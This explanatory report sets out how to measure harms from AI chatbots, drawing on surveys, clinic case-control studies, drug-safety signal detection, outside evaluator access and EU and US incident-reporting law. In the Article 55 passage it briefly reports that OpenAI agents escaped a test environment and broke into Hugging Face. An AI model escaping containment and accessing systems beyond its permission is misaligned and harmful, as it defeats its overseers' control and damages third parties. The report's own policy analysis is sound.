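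Haidt also argues that an experiment on individuals can miss a harm that comes from everybody using the same product. A girl who quits Instagram alone may feel worse because her friends are still on it. To test this, Orben and her colleagues have designed a trial in Bradford, England, in which whole year groups of pupils cut down together. Chatbots could have a similar effect. When some participants in Zhao's trial lost access to AI, they turned to friends and colleagues, who were still willing to help. In an office or school where everyone has stopped asking one another, a person who gives up the chatbot alone may have nobody to ask. A trial there would show little benefit from quitting, even if chatbots had made the whole place lonelier.

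## What a sound monitoring system would need

A monitoring system would combine sources so that each covers part of what the others miss. For example, a trial with a few thousand volunteers is too small to detect psychosis, and a psychiatric clinic doesn't see chatbot users who stayed well. Nobody runs a system like this for AI. In 2021, Revealing Reality found the same gap for online harm in general. Platforms published transparency reports, charities ran surveys and helplines tallied their calls, but each did so for its own purposes, and none set out to track the total amount of harm over time.

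### Fixing what to count

A monitoring team should write its case definition before it collects anything. Without one, different things can be counted together, as when companies ticked NCMEC's "Generative AI" box both for fake images and for real images in training data. For bad medical advice, a case might be an adult who asked a chatbot about symptoms, put off seeing a doctor for at least two days because of the answer, and then needed treatment that an earlier visit would probably have avoided. Critics who think two days is too strict or too lax can see exactly where they disagree.

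A definition can also be too narrow to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues suggest checking how many recorded cases fit only part of it. For example, a team that counts suicides among teenagers who confided in a chatbot will find very few, but it may come across many suicides among adults who did so, or many suicide attempts by teenagers. If these partial matches greatly outnumber the full ones, the team should probably widen its definition.

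Levels of severity and duration also need written definitions. "Mild" could mean distress that passed within a day, "moderate" a week or more of lost sleep or work, and "severe" hospital treatment or the loss of more than a month's income. If the wording later has to change, researchers can spend a year asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one, then compare the answers to measure the effect of the wording. This would have let EU Kids Online work out how much of its rise from 7% to 23% came from the change in questionnaire.

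The team also needs to know how much people use AI. Companies have to report how many miles their self-driving cars travel in California, but Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the number of American chatbot users. A regulator could make such estimates unnecessary by requiring every large provider to publish its monthly numbers of users and conversations by country, age group and subject.

Mengesha and colleagues use both numbers to sort each harm into one of four trajectories. A harm is "escalating" if harm per use rises while use holds steady or grows, and "mitigating" if use grows but harm per use doesn't. It is "concentrating" if fewer people use the system but those who do fare worse or no better, and "receding" if neither use nor harm per use is rising. The labels help officials choose a response, such as protecting a small group when harm is concentrating, but they can also mislead.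 The invented chatbot whose use tripled while its harm per conversation halved would count as "mitigating", even though the number of people it hurt rose from 200 in the first year to 300 in the second.

### Surveys for common harms

A repeated probability survey can find people who never went to a doctor, a lawyer or a newspaper. It should ask whether the person had a particular encounter, whether it harmed them, how badly and for how long. Because some people don't notice slow harm, it should also ask everyone, including people who never use AI, about sleep, friends and money.

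The size of the survey depends on how rare the harm is. To compare two yearly waves, statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the *power*) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the share of people harmed goes from p₁ to p₂, each wave then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise by half, the formula gives these sizes:

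| People harmed in a year | After a rise by half | People needed in each wave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 780,000 |

A harm that is ten times rarer needs a survey about ten times larger. These sample sizes are minimums, because they assume a simple random sample and perfect answers. If 1% of unharmed people wrongly say yes, a rise from 1% to 1.5% shows up as a rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, and each wave needs about 14,000 people instead of 7,700. Even with perfect answers, a sample of 3,488, like Pew's in June 2026, could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if it reached about 1.8%.

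Even a survey of 7,700 people gives little detail about severe harm. If 20% of them had an encounter and 1% were harmed, about 1,540 would report an encounter, enough for a good estimate, and 77 would report harm. If one in ten of those harms was severe, there would be about 8 severe cases, too few to tell whether teenagers fared worse than adults.

The signs of suicidal planning that OpenAI reported in 0.15% of weekly users are rarer still. A survey of 10,000 chatbot users would include about 15 such people, though chance could put the number anywhere from 8 to 23. If a chatbot had made things worse for one in ten of them, the survey would find one or two, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 100 other people would wrongly report the same harm. Surveys suit harms that affect at least one person in a hundred or so. For rarer harms, researchers have to look where cases are concentrated.

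### Clinics for rare, severe harms

Doctors can track flu without testing the whole population. In England, a network of general practices has reported its flu-like cases every week since the 1960s, and officials know how many patients those practices have. Epidemiologists call such places *sentinel* sites. The Danish and Tennessee searches of psychiatric records fell short of this because staff wrote about chatbots only when the subject came up. Staff at a sentinel clinic would ask every new patient the same few questions and report the answers even when nobody mentioned AI.

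A study of this kind would need a manageable number of people. At 25 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a region the size of Central Denmark, with 1.4 million residents, has about 350 new cases a year, and four such regions would have 1,400. Researchers could then find 1,400 people without psychosis, of the same ages and from the same neighbourhoods, and ask both groups about their earlier chatbot use. Suppose that 15% of the patients and 8% of the others had used a chatbot for hours most nights. The odds of heavy use would be about twice as high among the patients, and because psychosis is rare, this would mean that heavy users were about twice as likely to develop it.

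This design, a *case-control study*, needs far fewer people than a trial because it starts with those who are already ill. Its weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. People often withdraw and stop sleeping before anyone recognises a psychosis, and they may turn to a chatbot during those months. The researchers would have to ask whether patients used chatbots before their first symptoms and, where a patient agrees, check the dates in the chat history.

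Helplines could give an earlier warning. If staff recorded whether each caller mentioned an AI system, and which one, a jump in such calls after a new model's release would show within weeks. But a jump after a television documentary would look the same, so helpline figures can only be a reason to investigate further.

### From a suspicion to a rate

Drug regulators have the most experience with this problem. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, several countries set up schemes through which doctors can report any suspected side effect without having to prove that the drug caused it. Britain's Yellow Card scheme dates from 1964. Most side effects go unreported, and many reports describe coincidences, so regulators don't calculate a drug's risk by dividing the number of reports by the number of patients. They look for a *signal*, a pattern strong enough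 to justify a proper study.

A common method is to compare the share of one product's reports that concern a given harm with the share for all other products. Suppose a chatbot registry holds 400 reports about one product, 40 of them (10%) about delusions, and 3,000 about all the others, 75 of them (2.5%) about delusions. The ratio of the two shares is 4. Drug regulators often treat a ratio above 2, with at least three cases, as worth investigating. The method doesn't require knowing how many people use each product. But publicity linking one chatbot to delusions could raise the ratio by itself.

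The next step is a *cohort study*, which follows users and comparable non-users and counts new cases in both groups. A vaccine for babies against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, shows how the two steps fit together. The United States licensed it in 1998. By July 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the vaccine-reporting system held 15 reports of vaccinated babies whose bowel had folded in on itself. Officials calculated that 14 to 16 babies would develop this condition within a week of a dose by chance, so the number of reports alone did not show that the vaccine was causing it. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the real number was probably well above what chance would produce, and officials suspended use of the vaccine while researchers investigated.

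Piotr Kramarz and colleagues then examined the records of about 463,000 children in American health plans, some 56,000 of whom had received the vaccine. The condition was many times more common in the week after a dose, which amounted to roughly one extra case for every 11,000 children vaccinated. By then the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine.

The same steps would work for chatbots. To detect a doubling of the yearly risk of psychosis, a cohort study would need to follow about 94,000 people in each group for a year, which is feasible with health records but not with interviews. But a chatbot is harder to study than a vaccine because its maker may replace the model every few months and one person may use three products. Each report would have to include the product, the model version and the date.

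Slow reporting is another problem. Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database received its reports on self-driving cars an average of 170 days after the event. By then, the model involved may already be off the market. The team uses past delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported, a method known as *nowcasting*. This works only while the delays stay similar, so a registry that people can report to directly would be better.

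### Company data and a comparison group

Only the companies have enough data to measure rare events inside conversations. Suppose a new model raised the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.165%. To detect this, a company would need about 1.1 million users on each of the new and old models, or about one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users per group. If the company chose at random who got the new model first, the two groups would otherwise be alike, so comparing them would show the new model's effect. Many companies already release updates in stages, so this would take little extra work.

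Outsiders need to be able to check the results. One model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to the public. In late 2026, two AI companies agreed to give outside evaluators some access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

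These agreements are a real advance in judging whether a model is dangerous, but they may not produce a harm rate for the public. The four organisations mostly study what models can do, whether models deceive their overseers and how models work inside, and they would need different staff to study users. Employee-level access could in principle include usage data, but the agreed scope can also exclude it. An agreement designed to monitor harm would give the assessors the right to draw a random sample of conversations, apply their own case definition, and publish the share that meets it, along with the error rate.

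A comparison group also helps measure harm avoided, which hardly anyone reports. If chatbots send some people to hospital in time and keep others at home too long, the difference in late diagnoses between users and similar non-users reflects the net effect. A survey can then ask about harm caused and harm avoided separately, using the same severity levels for both. Revealing Reality asked for something similar because posts about self-harm distress some readers and support others.

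The rotavirus vaccine shows what can go wrong when a decision is based only on the harm a product causes. Vaccinating every American baby would have caused about 360 extra bowel blockages a year, while rotavirus was putting more than 50,000 American children in hospital. In poorer countries it was killing several hundred thousand children a year, but those countries never adopted the vaccine, and replacements did not arrive until 2006. American officials had reason to be cautious because their patients had access to good hospitals, but the harm the vaccine would have prevented should have counted for more in poorer countries.

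A sound system would also have to publish its results, no matter whom they embarrass. Meta kept its survey of bad experiences on Instagram inside the company for two years. Government statisticians avoid this by announcing publication dates in advance and keeping to them. An AI monitoring body could do the same, and publish its questions and case definitions before it had any results. The rule should apply to everyone, since a charity that finds less harm than it expected, or a ministry whose new law changed nothing, also has a motive to withhold its findings.

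### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest, but its AI Act requires reports of serious incidents rather than measurement of how often they occur. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of reporting as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building trust, but not estimating a rate of harm. The table compares the AI Act with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act.

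| Rule | Who has to act | What they must do | Applies from | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 | No duty to publish reports |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Makers of "high-risk" systems | Collect and analyse data on the system in use, following a written plan | August 2026 on paper, largely December 2027 in practice | No duty to publish |
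| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of "high-risk" systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | August 2026 on paper, largely December 2027 in practice | No duty to publish reports |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
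| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state | January 2027 | Yearly reports from a state oversight office |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. A company must report within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law on a wide scale. The duty begins once the company has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. For a death, suspicion is enough. A doctor with a Yellow Card needs no more than a suspicion in any case, and the doctor isn't the party that would be blamed.

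Article 73, which requires companies to report incidents with high-risk AI systems, took effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, European Union amendments had come into force that delay most of the high-risk rules, including the ones that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and from August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter. The amended Act also exempts most systems on the market before the new dates, unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards. The reporting duty therefore covers a class of systems that hardly exists in law yet, and few reports are likely before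 December 2027.

The authorities aren't ready either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by July 2026, and only a few member states had told it which office a company should contact.

When the rules do apply, they will cover a narrow range of harm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes draft guidance that limits reports to the four kinds of outcome named in the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the draft, a breach of rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025). The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, policing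 and access to essential services. Asking a general chatbot about stomach pain, or confiding in one every night, will usually fall outside that list.

Article 55 matters most for the big chatbots. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

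*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. If a regulator has to ask for these figures, the reporting duty isn't yet providing them. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations would concern break-ins by AI agents and would add little to what is known about harm to ordinary users.

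The American state laws reach even fewer cases. California's covers events such as the theft of a model or loss of control over one, if either leads to injury. It also covers harm from "catastrophic" risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 40 suicides in 40 different towns would probably not qualify. Mengesha and colleagues write that neither state law requires public disclosure. That is true of individual reports, but California's emergency office must publish its yearly summary. They also found no other jurisdiction with a mandate in May 2026, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had already listed China as having one.

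Even if every company complied perfectly with all of these rules, officials would have only a list of severe events, with no usage figures to divide it by and no information on milder harms. Article 72 is the most promising place to fix this. Mengesha and colleagues complain that it requires companies to collect data on their systems but specifies no method for analysing the data. The July amendments oblige the Commission to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans required under Article 72 by 2 September 2027. Without a new law, the template could require a case definition, monthly usage figures and a classifier's error rates.

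### Privacy and cost

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so opening the records to researchers could cause harm. Researchers could do much of the work without reading them. A team could send its case definition to the company, which would apply it to the records on its own servers and send back totals, leaving out any group small enough to identify someone. Someone independent would still have to read a sample, because otherwise the only estimate of the error rate would be the company's. Clinicians could do this in a secure room, with names and places removed. Asking users for consent would be more respectful, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

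Linking chatbot accounts to health records is the most useful step for research, but it also carries the greatest privacy risk. A leak that exposed which patients had discussed suicide would harm more people than many of the incidents the system is meant to count. Linking should probably be limited to volunteers, and a body other than the AI company should hold the link.

Cost is a weaker objection. If each careful interview cost $100, surveying 7,700 people once would cost $770,000, compared with the $632 million in losses from AI-related investment fraud that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. Clinics would need to pay staff for a few extra minutes per patient. But a full monitoring plan could cost a small company more than its product earns, so monitoring duties should grow with the number of users.

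### Whether to wait

The hardest objection is that all this takes years while the products are in use now. Orben's cycle of technology panics ends with answers that come too late. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025, in *Science*) opens with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether such technologies do harm at all. Orben and Matias blame a loop in which companies underfund safety research and withhold data, so researchers can't produce strong evidence in time, and governments don't regulate without it.

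The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, summarises their proposals. The public would report harm to open registries, much as people report polluted rivers. Officials would add a field for digital technology, including AI, to existing records of deaths and domestic violence. An independent body might also rank products by their potential for harm, as happens with some chemicals, to give companies a reason to make safer ones.

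The registries would record harms that no journalist hears about. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* adds that experts alienate people with urgent problems by telling them to wait for more evidence. But like the Yellow Card, the registries would flag possible harms without showing how common they are. A new box on death certificates could go wrong in the same way as the box on NCMEC's form, unless coroners had a written rule for when to tick it.

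Their most important proposal is "minimum viable evidence". A panel of experts, members of the public or people affected would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy, and researchers would test remedies while still gathering evidence of harm. If a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence. This would reduce the incentive to withhold data, which companies can now do and then point to the lack of proof.

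A monitoring system could repeat the mistakes of social media research faster. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that researchers should address that field's recurring flaws before a flood of studies on AI and children arrives. A panel that requires little evidence before acting could approve a remedy for a harm that doesn't exist, or one that takes away something that helps people. The evidence required should therefore depend on what people would lose and how easily officials can reverse the remedy. A weak signal might be enough to test a later bedtime reminder or a more prominent helpline number. A ban on companion chatbots for all teenagers should need much stronger evidence, because some teenagers may have nobody else to talk to.

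Testing the remedy also produces some of the missing evidence. Suppose a company switches on a new safeguard for a random half of its teenage users in January and for the rest in July. If those with the safeguard sleep better in spring, the test has protected half of them early and shown that the product was reducing their sleep. If sleep doesn't differ between the groups, the safeguard may be useless or the harm may be smaller than people feared, and the company can try something else in July.
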